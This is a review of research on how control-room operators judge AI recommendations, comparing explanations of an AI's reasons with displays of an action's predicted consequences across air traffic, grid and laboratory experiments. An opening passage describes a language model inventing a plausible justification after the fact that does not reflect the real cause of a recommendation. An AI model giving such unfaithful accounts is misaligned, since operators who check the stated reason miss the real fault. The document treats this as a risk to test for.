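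Readers can't detect an explanation invented afterwards by judging how well the reasons fit. Wang and colleagues had three people rate the "faithfulness" of a language model's explanations, and the median scores ranged from 5 to 6.7 out of 7. But the raters judged how well each part of the explanation supported the recommendation, and a persuasive invented explanation would also score well on that. A more direct test is to remove the stated reason and run the software again. If it still recommends a right turn after engineers delete the military area from its data, the area wasn't the reason. A controller has no time for this, but a developer could do it on thousands of recorded cases before the system enters service. EASA's concept paper includes an objective for developers to ensure that explanations are valid, but gives no specific method for meeting it.

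An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. An active military area is a good reason not to turn left, whatever led the software to recommend turning right. But the explanation can lead the operator to check the wrong thing. Suppose the software recommended turning right because of old wind data, and a language model then justified the turn by citing the military area. The controller confirms that the area is active and accepts the recommendation, having used up the available time without checking the wind data.

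### The case for explaining

Supporters of explanations argue that people can't find faults in reasoning they can't see. EASA considers an explanation relevant if the person receiving it can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate.

Accountability is another argument for explanations. In EASA's scheme, the human user remains accountable for the operation both when AI assists with decisions and when it acts under human oversight. It seems unfair to hold controllers responsible for a turn they had no way to evaluate. Explanations might also teach operators how the system reasons, so that they need less help later. They might also reveal when a new situation has broken one of the system's assumptions. For example, an agent that has always found a runway open may keep planning to use it after it closes, and an operator who can see that assumption can correct for it.

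EASA recognises that a long explanation takes effort to absorb and may be useless in an emergency, while a very short one may not help the operator understand the advice. Under its objectives, developers should set the amount of detail according to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust in the system, and let users request more. The advice about trust is questionable. EASA suggests that people who trust a system may accept less detail. This is probably true, but an operator who already over-relies on the machine would then get the least information for catching its errors.

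EASA wants information provided before an action that affects the operation, such as lowering the landing gear. But when time is critical, it sees "no need or benefit" in a real-time explanation and would provide one afterwards. Chen and colleagues likewise suggested that operators in a hurry may be able to do without the reasoning. A situation that gives a controller 150 seconds may or may not count as time-critical.

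These objectives anticipate future requirements and are not yet binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of the concept paper's next issue, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still held that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context.

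### Experiments on accepting and rejecting advice

The experiment closest to a control task provides some support for explanations. Srivastava and Feigh asked 180 people recruited online to act as a spacecraft commander and decide whether to execute or abort a probe's landing on Mars. Participants studied six charts of the planned trajectory, which showed variables such as heating and acceleration, and made an initial decision. They then saw the AI's recommendation, which was right 60% of the time, and decided again. Some also received a one-sentence explanation, while others saw the conditions the AI had considered, including the weather, before they looked at the trajectory.

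Participants made the right final decision about 70% of the time when they had neither an explanation nor the information about conditions, and about 80% of the time when they had either or both. The explanations cited two or three of the charts, and when the AI was wrong, the cited charts contradicted its recommendation or were ambiguous. The explanations may have helped because participants could check them against the charts. Operators of a real system won't always be able to spot its errors this way.

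People who received only the explanation deferred to the AI slightly more than those who saw the conditions. Even with support, participants agreed with roughly 40% of the wrong recommendations. The data for the groups without explanations came from earlier experiments, which weakens the comparison. Participants had no time limit, and the spacecraft waited while they thought.

When people judge used-car prices, explanations seem mainly to make them more likely to accept an AI's advice. Mishra and colleagues gave 240 people photographs, specifications and advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants followed 74.6% of the correct advice when it came with written explanations and 69.9% when it did not. They rejected 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. These rates give a d′ of about 0.27 without explanations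 and 0.35 with them, and a c of −0.39 and −0.49. The experiment found no reliable improvement in participants' ability to tell right advice from wrong, and they would have done better to accept all the advice.

Mishra and colleagues also tried showing separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications. Participants then accepted correct advice more often (74.7%, up from 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8%, down from 41.9%). They appeared to treat agreement between the two assessments as proof that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was no more accurate when the assessments agreed. An operator could make the same mistake with two indicators that rely on the same faulty sensor.

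Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice itself. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel of a pattern. The students answered first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a language model's reasons or a heat map.

| | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
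| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made the students slightly more confident (p = .010) but did not detectably improve their accuracy. With only 27 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on accuracy.

In a follow-up with 100 students, those who had AI support solved between 53.5% and 60.5% of the puzzles, compared with 24.6% for those working alone. Adding reasons, a heat map or the AI's probability for each option did not significantly improve on showing its answer alone. Students who read the language model's reasons corrected 16.2% of its errors, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, but the variation across the groups fell just short of significance (p = .055).

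The results were very different when 80 students answered verbal logic questions from a law school admission test with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Students who saw the AI's answer and a language model's reasons for it scored 72.5%, against 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. They followed more of the correct answers (89.2% against 62.5%) and corrected more of the wrong ones (47.5% against 27.5%), so the explanations did more than increase agreement with the AI.

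Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons suit a written problem because the reader can compare each step with the question, whereas in a visual puzzle the reader must translate words into shapes. The two experiments also used different AI models, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, written reasons may help more with a procedure or a maintenance log than with a radar picture. Even in the verbal task, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

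Correct advice can also come with a bad explanation. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, 160 people classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, and the analysis covered explanations attached to correct advice. Participants were right 92.5% of the time with matching explanations, 87.9% with advice alone and 86.0% with mismatched explanations. Mismatched explanations therefore lacked the benefit of matching ones, but they lowered accuracy only slightly compared with advice alone. Perhaps many people ignored the explanation and followed the advice.

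The experiment also tested whether explanations help people learn the task. When participants later classified new buildings without help, those who had seen correct explanations scored 72.5%, compared with 63.3% for those who had seen mismatched ones. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that mismatched explanations harm learning, but the difference isn't significant after their correction for multiple comparisons (p = .085). Both groups outscored people who had never had AI support (51.3%).

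### Reading time and diagnosis after a failure

None of these experiments set a short deadline, so they give little evidence on whether operators would have time to read an explanation. Wang and colleagues measured this for everyday suggestions on a simulated smartwatch. They showed 44 people videos filmed from a wearer's point of view, followed by a recommendation such as opening a music playlist. Some explanations were ordinary text. Others used icons and a few words to show what the AI had inferred about the wearer's goal, activity and location, and the object in use.

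Compared with no explanation, ordinary text added 4.65 to people's response times and the structured version added 1.93. The paper doesn't state the unit, but it is presumably seconds. If a control-room explanation took as long to read, the difference could matter, because the controller with a 40-second deadline had only 5 seconds left to test the turn, and ordinary text would use nearly all of them.

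The structured explanations raised acceptance by about seven percentage points. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether the accepted recommendations were right, so the increase could reflect better decisions or just more agreement. The format is easy to check because people know where they are and what they are doing, so they can spot a wrong inference immediately. But participants were somewhat less satisfied with it and missed the detail of full sentences.

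Explanations may be more useful when the operator has time to investigate. Singh and colleagues tested their world-model pictures on 70 people who watched a software agent fail to make coffee in a game-like world. The experimenters had moved, blocked or removed an object, and participants had to identify the object and what had happened to it from 16 combinations. Participants who saw pictures of what the agent had expected were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for those who didn't. Both groups took about three and a half minutes per failure.

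This is a large improvement in diagnosing an agent that acts in a changing environment, but it doesn't show that people could reject a bad action before it takes effect. The experimenters had already found the moment when the agent went wrong and included it among the four snapshots. Participants who saw the explanations also reported trusting the agent more, although they had watched it fail in every scenario.

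## Displays of what the proposed action will do

A controller deciding whether to accept a turn may care more about how far apart the aircraft will pass than about how the software chose the turn. A consequence display (level 3 of the SAT model) shows that predicted distance.

To make the prediction, software needs the current state of the system, a model of how that state changes, and the proposed action. It applies the action to the current state, computes the state a moment later, and repeats the step until it reaches the end of a chosen period, the horizon. If x is the state at step k, a is the action and w stands for outside influences such as wind or electricity demand, each step is

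$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k,\, a,\, w_k)$$

The prediction can be wrong if the starting state is out of date, the model f is too crude, the forecast of w is mistaken, or people do not carry out the action as the software assumed.

Simulating a grid or a chemical plant produces thousands of numbers, but a display has room for only a few. An air traffic controller might see the closest distance between two aircraft, a grid operator the load on the busiest line as a percentage of its limit, and a plant operator a temperature curve. Designers can also show the time left before a value reaches a limit. Trujillo (1998), in *Pilot Mental Workload with Predictive System Status Information*, compared such a countdown with a notice that a reading was changing abnormally, and with no prediction.

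### Predictor displays in manual and process control

Engineers worked on such displays long before anyone applied AI to control rooms. *A Fundamental Study of Predictive Display Systems* (Warner, 1969) traces the idea to Ziebolz and Paynter, who in 1953 proposed running a model of a system much faster than the system itself. Charles Kelley developed the idea into an instrument for operators. *Advanced Display Concepts in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Clark, Banks and colleagues) quotes his description of an electronic model that runs 500 times faster than real time and restarts from fresh sensor readings 50 times a second. At that rate, each run covers about the next ten seconds.

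The instrument suits systems that respond slowly, such as submarines, because an operator may make a second adjustment before seeing the effect of the first. Clark and colleagues give the example of the water level in a boiling-water reactor. Their display plots the level over the past 40 seconds and the predicted level over the next 40, along with the levels at which the turbine and the reactor would shut down. If the operator overcorrects a slow fall, the predicted curve changes immediately, and the operator can readjust the controls before the water level has changed much.

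Warner distinguishes displays by what the model assumes about the operator's actions. In on-line prediction, the model uses the current position of the real control, so the operator has to move that control to see what would happen. In exploratory prediction, the operator tries a setting in the model first and applies it to the real system only when satisfied. In a spacecraft rendezvous task that Warner cites, operators used 16% to 30% less fuel when the display predicted the effect of a hypothetical input rather than their current one. A recommendation waiting for consent, shown with its predicted result, is closer to exploratory prediction.

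In Warner's experiment, people had to bring a simulated object to a target as quickly as possible by reversing a control at the right moment. Their timing was consistently accurate with exploratory prediction, but with a normal display their performance varied more and generally got worse the further ahead they had to predict in their heads. On-line prediction worked nearly as well as exploratory prediction if the task did not require very quick decisions.

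In remote driving, a predictive display can partly offset the effects of delay. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* describes a simulation by Brudnak in which a half-second delay cut drivers' speed by 30% and increased their deviation from the path by 148%. Adding a predictive display then raised speed by 29% and reduced deviation by 35%. Drivers therefore got back to about 90% of their original speed, but still strayed about 60% further from the path than they did without a delay.

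Clark and colleagues call the findings on predictor displays "almost unequivocal", but concede that some early experiments were closer to demonstrations. In one submarine study they describe, tracking error did not differ among four displays, and the predictor was better only when the operator had to avoid a homing torpedo. Most of these experiments involved continuous steering, where a person can correct a mistake a moment later, but a controller who accepts a bad turn may not be able to.

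### A worked example with two aircraft

Suppose aircraft A is at (0, 0), with coordinates in nautical miles, and is flying east at 8 nautical miles a minute (480 knots). Aircraft B is at (40, −36), flying north at the same speed and altitude. The rules require the aircraft to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart.

Let r be the position of B relative to A, which is (40, −36), and v the velocity of B relative to A, which is (0, 8) − (8, 0) = (−8, 8). If neither aircraft changes course or speed, their relative position after t minutes is r + vt. The length of this vector is smallest at

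$$t^* = -\frac{r \cdot v}{|v|^2}, \qquad d_{\min} = |r + v\,t^*|$$

Here r·v is −608 and |v|² is 128, so the closest approach comes after 4.75 minutes. B will then be 2 miles east and 2 miles north of A, a distance of about 2.8 miles. (A negative t* would mean that the aircraft were already moving apart.)

The software recommends slowing A to 7 miles a minute, or 420 knots.

| A's actual speed | Closest approach | Time from now |
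|---|---|---|
| 8.0 (no action) | 2.8 miles | 4.75 minutes |
| 7.0 (as instructed) | 6.4 miles | 5.03 minutes |
| 7.4 | 4.9 miles | 4.92 minutes |

A display that shows only "6.4 miles" suggests a comfortable margin, but a speed error of 24 knots is enough to remove it. If A flies at 7.4 miles a minute, because the pilot slows too little or the wind around A differs from the forecast, the aircraft will pass 4.9 miles apart and break the rule.

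The separation falls below 5 miles once A's speed exceeds about 7.38 miles a minute, so the controller needs to know roughly how likely that is. If actual speeds follow a bell curve centred on the instructed speed, the chance of losing separation is about 3% with a standard deviation of 0.2 miles a minute and about 17% with 0.4, but the screen shows the same single line in both cases.

A display could instead show a range, such as 4.9 to 7.9 miles for speeds between 7.4 and 6.6. It could also show the condition the forecast depends on, such as "at least 5 miles if A flies at 443 knots or less". The condition may be more useful to a controller in a hurry, who can compare the speed in it with the speed on the radar.

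The 6.4-mile separation also depends on A slowing immediately. Every minute of delay reduces it by about 0.75 miles, so after about 110 seconds the manoeuvre no longer keeps the aircraft 5 miles apart. If carrying out the instruction takes 90 seconds, as in the earlier example, the controller has only about 20 seconds to decide. A forecast that leaves out these delays overstates the separation, and controllers with the least time are least able to correct for it.

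### Grid assistants that let operators test switching actions

Grid operators have long had a similar tool in the load-flow calculation, which computes how much power each line will carry for a given pattern of generation, demand and switch positions. When a line is overloaded, they can pay power stations to change their output (redispatch), or open and close switches so that the power takes another route. Switching costs very little, but there are too many combinations for a person to try them all. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) explains that operators mostly looked for solutions by hand, using their experience, and then checked their choice in a simulation tool.

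The company enliteAI built an assistant that explores possible actions for the operator. In *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero*, Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2022) trained a software agent by trial and error on a simulated grid with 118 substations. When the grid approaches an unsafe state, the assistant shows a ranked list of switching actions. The operator can test each one in a load-flow simulation, check whether the grid would survive the loss of a further line, and confirm the best action.

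The 2022 version produced recommendations in under a second. Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) reported under three seconds for theirs in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*. Operators have from a few minutes to several hours to relieve an overload, so computing time was already a small part of the problem. Both papers evaluated the agent in simulation and did not measure how well operators judged its suggestions.

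Dorfer and colleagues found that testing actions helped the agent. When it took its neural network's first choice, it kept the grid running for 50.4% of the time steps. When it simulated the network's top 25 choices and took the one that left the least congestion, the figure rose to 65.3%. An operator who tests several candidates might benefit in the same way, though the agent had already done much of that testing before the list appeared.

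Newer tools are closer to real control rooms. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes a tool for planning the next day's switching. Operational planners at two European grid companies were evaluating it in May 2026. Planners in Germany have about 45 minutes for this stage and those in Belgium aim to finish in under 30, so the tool has to produce results within 15 minutes to leave time for review. It searches with the "DC approximation", which reduces the load-flow equations to a linear system (*Accelerated DC loadflow solver for topology optimization*, 2025). On the larger of two test grids, this search evaluated 768,064 switching combinations in three minutes. The tool then checks the promising ones with the full "AC" equations.

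Bessa's *AINETUS* presents an open-source platform for real-time work, whose partners include enliteAI and the grid companies RTE and TenneT. The platform links a grid simulator to an operator's screen that shows AI suggestions, and it includes a module meant to predict when the AI agent will fail. GridOptions, a tool of the same generation, is one of the first AI decision tools deployed in a control room, according to Leyli-abadi and colleagues.

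Language models are also becoming a way to run these simulations. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) surveys systems such as GridMind and X-GridAgent, which take requests in ordinary language and call load-flow software to carry them out. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, suggest that such an assistant could let trainees explore a grid's behaviour without mastering every tool's interface. The load-flow software still produces the forecast, but the language model influences what gets simulated and how the operator sees the results.

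### The case for showing consequences

The best argument for a consequence display is that it uses the quantities the operator is responsible for. In the reward breakdown in the previous section, the right turn scored −10 for separation, and a controller would need to know the scoring system to interpret that. A consequence display would instead show the predicted separation and the required minimum, as in "6.4 miles, minimum 5", which a controller can read directly.

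A display also spares the operator the hardest part of the check, which is working out t*. Few people could do this in their heads while handling other traffic, and Warner's results suggest that people's estimates get worse the further ahead they have to predict. With a display, a controller with only 5 seconds left to test a recommendation can at least see whether it resolves the conflict.

A forecast is also useful when nobody knows why the machine chose the action, because the predicted separation depends only on the aircraft and the manoeuvre. The same simulation can evaluate the operator's own changes. If the controller would rather slow A only to 7.2, the simulation can show that the separation will be about 5.6 miles.

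In *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance* (Wickens, Gempler and Morphew, 2000), pilots manoeuvred around another aircraft in a simulator. Adding layers of predictive information to the display improved their performance and lowered the workload they reported. Judging by a secondary task, the extra symbols did not appear to make them look at the display for longer.

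### Errors shared by the advice and the forecast

An agent that simulates its options and recommends the best one will recommend actions that look good in its simulation. If the consequence display runs the same model on the same data, it will show a good result whether the advice is right or wrong. The display therefore gives the operator no independent check on the advice, even though it looks like one.

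Suppose ten recommendations in 100 are wrong. Seven are wrong because of faulty data or a faulty model that the display also uses. The other three are wrong because the agent's search missed a problem that the simulation would reveal. An operator who reads every forecast perfectly can catch only those three. Seven of the 97 recommendations that pass are still wrong, so a reassuring display reduces the chance of error only from 10% to 7.2%.

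Westerbeck and colleagues show that two models can predict very different results for the same plan. On one grid, only 16.9% of the switching plans that the DC search proposed passed the AC check. In about a quarter of cases, the DC model predicted an improvement, but the AC calculation showed that the plan would fail to reduce the overload or would overload more lines. In many others, the AC calculation did not reach a solution, which may be a sign of voltage collapse. The tool runs the AC check before it shows planners any plans. If it had displayed the DC forecasts instead, planners would have seen a favourable prediction for every plan that failed the check.

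The AC check can remove errors caused by the simpler DC model, but it starts from the same wind and demand forecasts as the DC search, so it can't reveal mistakes in them. It also leaves out short-circuit and dynamic stability studies, which Westerbeck and colleagues leave to the operators when necessary. Operators who are short of time would do better to concentrate on the forecasts and these studies than to repeat the load-flow test.

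Designers can make the forecast more independent by running it on newer data or a separately built model, or by showing how old its inputs are. A second model needs maintenance, though, and will sometimes disagree with the first even when the advice is sound. Without some measure like these, the display is much better evidence that the machine followed its own method than that the action is safe.

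### Effects that the display leaves out

A forecast can be accurate and still mislead if the harm comes after the forecast ends. Suppose aircraft C is following 11 miles behind A at 8 miles a minute. Once A slows to 7, C gains a mile every minute and comes within 5 miles of A after six minutes. A display that stops when A and B are closest, after about five minutes, ends before this happens. A longer forecast won't help if the screen plots only the distance between A and B.

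Dorfer and colleagues' results show a version of the horizon problem. One of their agents tested all 2,000 switching actions available to it and always took the one with the least predicted immediate congestion. It kept the grid running for 61.1% of the time steps, compared with 65.3% for an agent that tested only 25 candidates from a network trained on longer sequences. Marot and colleagues noted that grid tools worked with such snapshots, which left operators to anticipate the long-term consequences alone.

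Snapshots can also make a good recommendation look ineffective. On one of Westerbeck's grids, no single switching action helped, but certain combinations cut the overload from 1,269 megawatts to about 160. An operator who tested the actions in such a plan one at a time would see no benefit from any of them and might reject the plan.

Errors accumulate with every step, so predictions become less accurate as the horizon is extended. Warner adds that a prediction running past the point of interest can distract the operator, while one that ends before it forces the operator to extrapolate.

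*Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) points out that a plan may reduce the load on the most heavily loaded line but require more switching, or more time away from the grid's normal layout. A display that plots only line loading would not show these side effects. Designers can add them, but each addition makes the display slower to read, and quick reading was a large part of the case for using it.

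### What happens when the forecast is wrong

An imperfect forecast may be better than none. Warner cites work by Bernotat in which even inaccurate predictions improved people's control of an undamped system that felt unstable. Kelley found the same, but as models became less accurate, the useful prediction horizon shortened and people took longer to learn the task.

Wickens and colleagues tested the problem more directly by making the predictor in their simulator wrong some of the time. Pilots' performance suffered somewhat, especially when the faulty prediction showed a more complicated conflict, which suggests that they were paying considerable attention to the predictor. However, they knew how unreliable it was, and they seemed to divide their attention sensibly between the prediction and the other aircraft's actual position. This is encouraging for displays that keep the raw data visible.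 But operators outside a laboratory rarely know how often a forecast is wrong, and they can't work out from an overall error rate which forecast to doubt.

One way to identify doubtful forecasts is to run the simulation several times with different assumptions. Fuxjäger and colleagues tested switching plans made for one wind forecast against four other scenarios. In two, all wind farms produced 10% more or 10% less than forecast. In the other two, output rose by 25% in one half of the grid and fell by 25% in the other. Over 75% of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small minority did much worse than doing nothing and led to "potentially disastrous overflows".

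For an operator, that minority matters more than the average. A display that showed the worst of the five results next to the expected one would distinguish a robust action from a fragile one, even if both had the same expected line loading. Fuxjäger and colleagues were considering a sensitivity module of this kind for their assistant. Four simulated futures are only a rough test, though, and the range will be misleadingly narrow if the real error is one that nobody thought to include.

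Showing uncertainty can also keep operators from acting on differences too small to matter. On Westerbeck's other grid, the best plan used two line disconnections and two changes inside substations, and left an overload of 905 megawatts. A simpler plan with only the two disconnections left an overload of 918 megawatts. The 13-megawatt difference barely exceeds typical forecast errors, and Westerbeck and colleagues expect operators to prefer the simpler plan. A ranked list without error ranges would put the more complicated plan first.

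Ranges could also make operators too cautious. In the aircraft example, even with the larger spread of speeds, slowing A to 7 miles a minute keeps the aircraft far enough apart 83% of the time, whereas doing nothing makes a loss of separation certain. A controller who sees that the range dips below 5 miles and rejects the advice without choosing another action makes matters worse. Slowing A a little more, to 6.8 miles a minute, would be better. The expected separation is then 7.2 miles, and the chance of falling below 5 miles drops from 17% to about 7%.

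## Experiments that compare reasons with predicted consequences

An operator can use the machine's reasons to find errors in its analysis, and a forecast to judge whether the recommended action will achieve its goal. A control-room screen may not have room for both, and an operator in a hurry may not have time to read them, so designers need to know which improves decisions more. Few experiments have compared them directly. The closest are from the University of Western Australia, where several researchers have used versions of a single task.

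### Choosing between two vehicles

Participants choose one of two uncrewed vehicles (aircraft, ground vehicles or boats) to send to a search area. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel and how easily others could discover it, and lower scores are better. The weight of each score changes from mission to mission. A map also shows four conditions, such as rain or traffic, each with a number that raises or lowers one of the scores. Only conditions on a vehicle's route affect its scores. A decision aid uses the same information to calculate which vehicle is better and recommends it, and the participant accepts the recommendation or chooses the other vehicle. After every mission, participants learn whether they and the aid were right.

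Suppose travel time has 80% of the weight. Vehicle 1 has a time score of 20, vehicle 2 has a time score of 24, and the two are otherwise equal. Traffic on vehicle 1's route adds 7, so its true time score is 27 and vehicle 2 is the better choice. An aid that doesn't account for the traffic will recommend vehicle 1.

In every error, as in this one, the aid overlooks a condition that matters or gets that condition's effect wrong. In some missions the error is too small to change the recommendation, so participants can't just reject the advice whenever they spot a mistake.

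### Adding reasoning, then projected effects

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, gave 142 students this task with one of three displays. The first showed no extra information. The "medium" display showed bars for the final scores the aid had calculated, which the researchers treated as the aid's reasoning. The "high" display also showed a symbol for each condition the aid had counted and the number it had added or subtracted for that condition. The researchers treated these symbols and numbers as projected effects.

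In the example above, the medium display would show bars of 20 and 24. To discover the error, a participant would have to find the traffic on the map and add 7. With the high display, the participant would only have to notice that there is no traffic symbol above vehicle 1's bar.

Every student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. Students chose the right vehicle in 89% of missions with recommendations and 85% without. The aid recommended the right vehicle 82.5% of the time, so students who had its recommendations did better than if they had accepted all of them.

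Extra information raised accuracy when it came with a recommendation. Students given both were right 91% of the time, about half a standard deviation better than those given only the recommendation. Without recommendations, the extra information made no detectable difference. Gegoff and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because people who have to decide for themselves have more reason to study the information. The students did seem to study it a little more closely without recommendations. They correctly judged whether it was accurate in 94% of those missions, compared with 93% of missions with recommendations, but this didn't lead to better choices.

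The evidence that extra information helps only alongside a recommendation is weak. The effect of extra information was significant with a recommendation and not without one, but a direct test found no significant difference between the two effects (p = .28), so they may be the same size.

Students did not choose significantly more accurately with the high display than with the medium one, either with recommendations (p = .16) or without them (p = .29). However, 48 students per group may have been too few to detect a modest advantage. The two displays did differ clearly in other ways.

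| | No extra information | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a correct choice | 14.2 s | 19.9 s | 15.7 s |
| Workload (0–100) | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |
| Trust (1–5) | – | 2.14 | 2.57 |
| Usability (0–100) | – | 57.4 | 62.6 |

These figures average the missions with and without recommendations. The high display contained everything in the medium one and more, yet students who used it were about four seconds faster. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to its simple graphics. It probably also helped that students could check the aid by matching symbols instead of redoing the sums, as they had to with the medium display. In the checking model, the high display seems to let a person find the same errors in less time, which helps an operator with a deadline.

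Trust and speed both increased, but no detectable gain in accuracy justified the added trust. Even the higher trust rating was below the midpoint of the scale, although the aid was right more than 80% of the time.

It is also debatable which display showed reasons and which showed consequences. A bar showing a vehicle's travel time, adjusted for traffic, is already a prediction of what will happen if the participant sends that vehicle. The symbols and numbers above the bar are closer to an explanation, because they show how the aid reached the prediction. Gegoff and colleagues used the opposite labels because they followed the SAT model, which puts projected effects at its highest level. If the labels are swapped, the experiment suggests that adding reasons to a forecast makes the forecast quicker to check, but it doesn't show what participants gain from a forecast when they already have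 the reasons.

In their 2023 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues found more hits with the high display than with the medium one. They counted a hit only if the participant also judged the aid's information correctly. This stricter definition might favour a display that makes missing conditions easy to see. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in 2025 students with the high display were no better at judging the information.

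### The same task with 12 seconds to decide

The students in the 2025 experiment had 60 seconds for each mission and used between 15 and 20. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds. The shorter limit made them less accurate and raised their workload. A fuller display improved accuracy, trust and usability ratings, but it did not reduce the harm from the shorter limit.

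Transparency can improve accuracy under time pressure without reducing the effect of time pressure, so this result does not show that transparency fails when people are hurried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with a sparse display are right 84% of the time when they have 25 seconds and 74% when they have 12. If a fuller display raises these figures to 88% and 78%, it adds four points at either limit, but the shorter limit still lowers accuracy by ten points. To reduce the effect of time pressure, a display would have to help more at 12 seconds than at 25.

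A 12-second limit would interrupt many people before they finished this task, because correct decisions averaged between 10 and 12 seconds in a later experiment with a 25-second limit. The symbols may be quick to compare, but participants still have to find the conditions on the map and work out which ones lie on a route.

Tatasciore and colleagues later noted that the benefit in the time-pressure experiment came more from accepting correct advice than from rejecting wrong advice, and that the fuller display made participants more inclined to agree with the aid. In another experiment from the same laboratory, a fuller display also failed to remove the harm done by a second task that competed for attention.

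These experiments don't test Chen and colleagues' suggestion to leave out the reasoning when time is short, because the fuller display included the reasoning. A display without it might have been quicker to read, or it might have lacked the details that made checking fast.

### More correct advice accepted, as much wrong advice accepted

In the confidence experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues gave 131 students an aid that was right 75% of the time. Each student completed 100 missions with a sparse display, which showed only how the aid had weighted the scores, and 100 with a fuller display that also showed the aid's calculations and their projected effects.

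| | Sparse display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 28% | 27% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias, c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |

In 100 missions, a typical student with the fuller display accepted about four more correct recommendations but still accepted about seven wrong ones.

The display helped students tell good advice from bad, but they also became more willing to accept advice in general. They therefore accepted more good advice, while the two changes cancelled out for bad advice and they accepted as much of it as before. An operator who used the same display and kept the original threshold for accepting advice would reject more bad advice.

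The six experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues pooled show the same pattern, in which d′ improved because participants accepted more correct advice, not because they rejected more wrong advice. Fuller displays also led to faster correct decisions, lower workload, higher trust and a stronger tendency to agree with the aid.

People did not reject more wrong advice with the fuller display, even though it was well suited to revealing the aid's errors. A missing symbol or a wrong number was visible on the screen, and the correct values were on the map. Real operators will often face errors that are much harder to see.

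### Showing the machine's confidence

If people look at the evidence but still tend to agree with the aid, a warning that its advice is doubtful might make them look more carefully. In the same 131-student experiment, about half the participants also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the aid was right that often.

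On average, the labels had no effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust. But the students accepted advice more often when the aid was highly confident than when it was only somewhat confident. The rates were 91% and 87% for correct advice, and about 36% and 26% for wrong advice. The students' ability to tell correct advice from wrong stayed about the same, so the labels changed how willing they were to agree without helping them find the errors. The fuller display didn't change this pattern.

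It makes sense to agree more often with a more reliable recommendation, and the students arguably should have done so even more. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the best value of c at their level of discrimination is about −0.2 for advice that is right 60% of the time and −1.2 for advice that is right 90% of the time. The students' values were −0.23 and −0.53, so they were close to the best value for the doubtful advice but too sceptical of the confident advice. They made the right decision in about 88% of the missions with highly confident advice, when accepting every recommendation would have given them 90%.

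If taking a wrong action is much worse than missing a good one, the students' caution is reasonable and the 36% is the more worrying figure. When a system shows high confidence because it has no data on a storm, operators will scrutinize its recommendation less, even though their own knowledge matters most in that situation.

In an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on in-flight icing, confidence information did reduce pilots' over-reliance. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time. A pilot could do well by rejecting all of it, and some reported doing so. If low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time, the label is still a reason to check the advice, but rejecting all of it would be wrong more often than not.

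Telling people to check doesn't seem to help much either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), participants whose trust did not match the aid's performance received a message telling them to take their time and examine the display carefully. The messages did not improve accuracy, but a fuller display did.

### Letting operators ask for more information

EASA wants developers to let users request more detail, which would spare operators explanations they don't need. People who ask for information might also read it more carefully. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments with 73 and 88 students, using an aid that was right 80% of the time. In one part of each experiment, students could choose between the sparse and the fuller display for each mission.

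Students chose the fuller display in 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, though it added no waiting time and did not clutter the screen. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 students never chose it and 12 always did. In the first, students who used both displays chose the fuller one for missions they had rated as harder. Those missions had an average difficulty rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for their other missions.

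Students were no more accurate when they could choose than when they had either display all the time. In the first experiment, choosing also raised workload, perhaps because it was an extra decision. Accuracy didn't fall either, so these results don't rule out displays on request, but they don't support the idea that people will study information more effectively because they asked for it.

A more basic problem with relying on requests is that operators may not ask for help when a mission looks easy, and it can look easy because the aid has left out the difficult part. In the first experiment, students rated difficulty before they saw the recommendation, so their ratings could reflect the mission's complexity but not whether the aid had made a mistake.

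The second experiment also suggests that people need practice to benefit from a fuller display. The fuller display gave no detectable advantage in the first block of 50 missions, but in the third block, students using it were faster and discriminated better than those using the sparse display. An hour-long control-room trial could therefore miss a benefit that appears after a week, though 150 vehicle missions are a weak basis for estimating how long a professional would need.

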